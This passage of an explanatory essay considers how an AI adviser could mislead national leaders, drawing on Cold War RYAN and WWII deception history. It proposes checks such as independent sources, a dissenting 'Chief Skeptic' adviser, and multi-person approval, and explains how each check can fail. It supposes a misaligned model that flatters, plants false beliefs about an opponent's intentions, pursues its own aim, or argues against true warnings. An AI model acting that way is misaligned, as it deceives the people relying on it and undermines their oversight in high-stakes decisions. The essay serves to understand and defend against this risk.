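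However, the people in the conspiracy experiments had no staff to check what the model told them and no important decision to make. Governments employ people to track their enemies' activities. An AI adviser would probably find it harder to convince a government of a fictitious fleet, which satellites could look for, than of a secret intention, which nobody could observe. In 1943, the British had likewise found it easier to convince the Germans that invented divisions existed than that an invasion was coming. The possibility that AI could create new beliefs is most worrying where evidence about an opponent is thin, as it often is about a foreign leader's intentions.

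### Checks and their limits

The check with the best historical support is to keep some sources out of the adviser's control. Rupp's reports and the radio monitoring gave Soviet leaders information that did not depend on RYAN. With an AI adviser, reports have to be summarised independently as well as collected independently. If the same model translates, sorts and summarises reports from five agencies, the leader does not have five independent sources.

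This check can fail even when officials understand the problem. One Allied planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy acts only on information that a second source has confirmed, so deceivers learned to supply the confirmation. The British, who were themselves running Germany's agents in Britain, did not realise for several years that the Germans were running the Allied agents in Holland.

A second adviser could argue against the first. A proposal in Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends replacing national security leaders' agreeable AI assistant with a "Chief Skeptic" that dissents. Stalin needed an adviser who was not afraid to contradict him. But human devil's advocates have sometimes backfired, and a leader may learn to ignore a sceptic who objects to everything. A misaligned model in this role could also argue against true warnings.

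Leaders can also follow TechTarget's advice to ask a model to compare several options and state what evidence would decide between them, instead of asking it to explain why one option is right. This takes little effort and may reduce flattery, but it would not stop a model pursuing its own aim.

RYAN suggests that leaders should ask for both reassuring and alarming evidence. By August 1984 a senior KGB officer was worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Markus Wolf, the East German intelligence chief, wanted regular judgements about whether events amounted to a crisis. But people may stop reading routine reassurance. The last head of the KGB recalled that RYAN had been reduced to regular reports that some country or other was not planning a nuclear attack in the next few days.

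Direct contact with the opponent helps when both sides want to avoid war, but it is dangerous when one of them is planning an attack. A leader can reduce that danger by treating the opponent's words as one piece of evidence and continuing to watch the other side's forces, as Israel did during Sadat's visit in 1977.

Finally, before taking steps they cannot reverse, governments can require stronger evidence and the agreement of several people who have seen that evidence separately. This follows from the difference between the 1-in-20 threshold for mobilising and the 80% threshold for striking first. These requirements are hardest to apply when an attack seems to be under way and time is short. The Soviet warning system of 1983, for example, gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Requiring several people to agree would also achieve little if they had all read the same AI summary.
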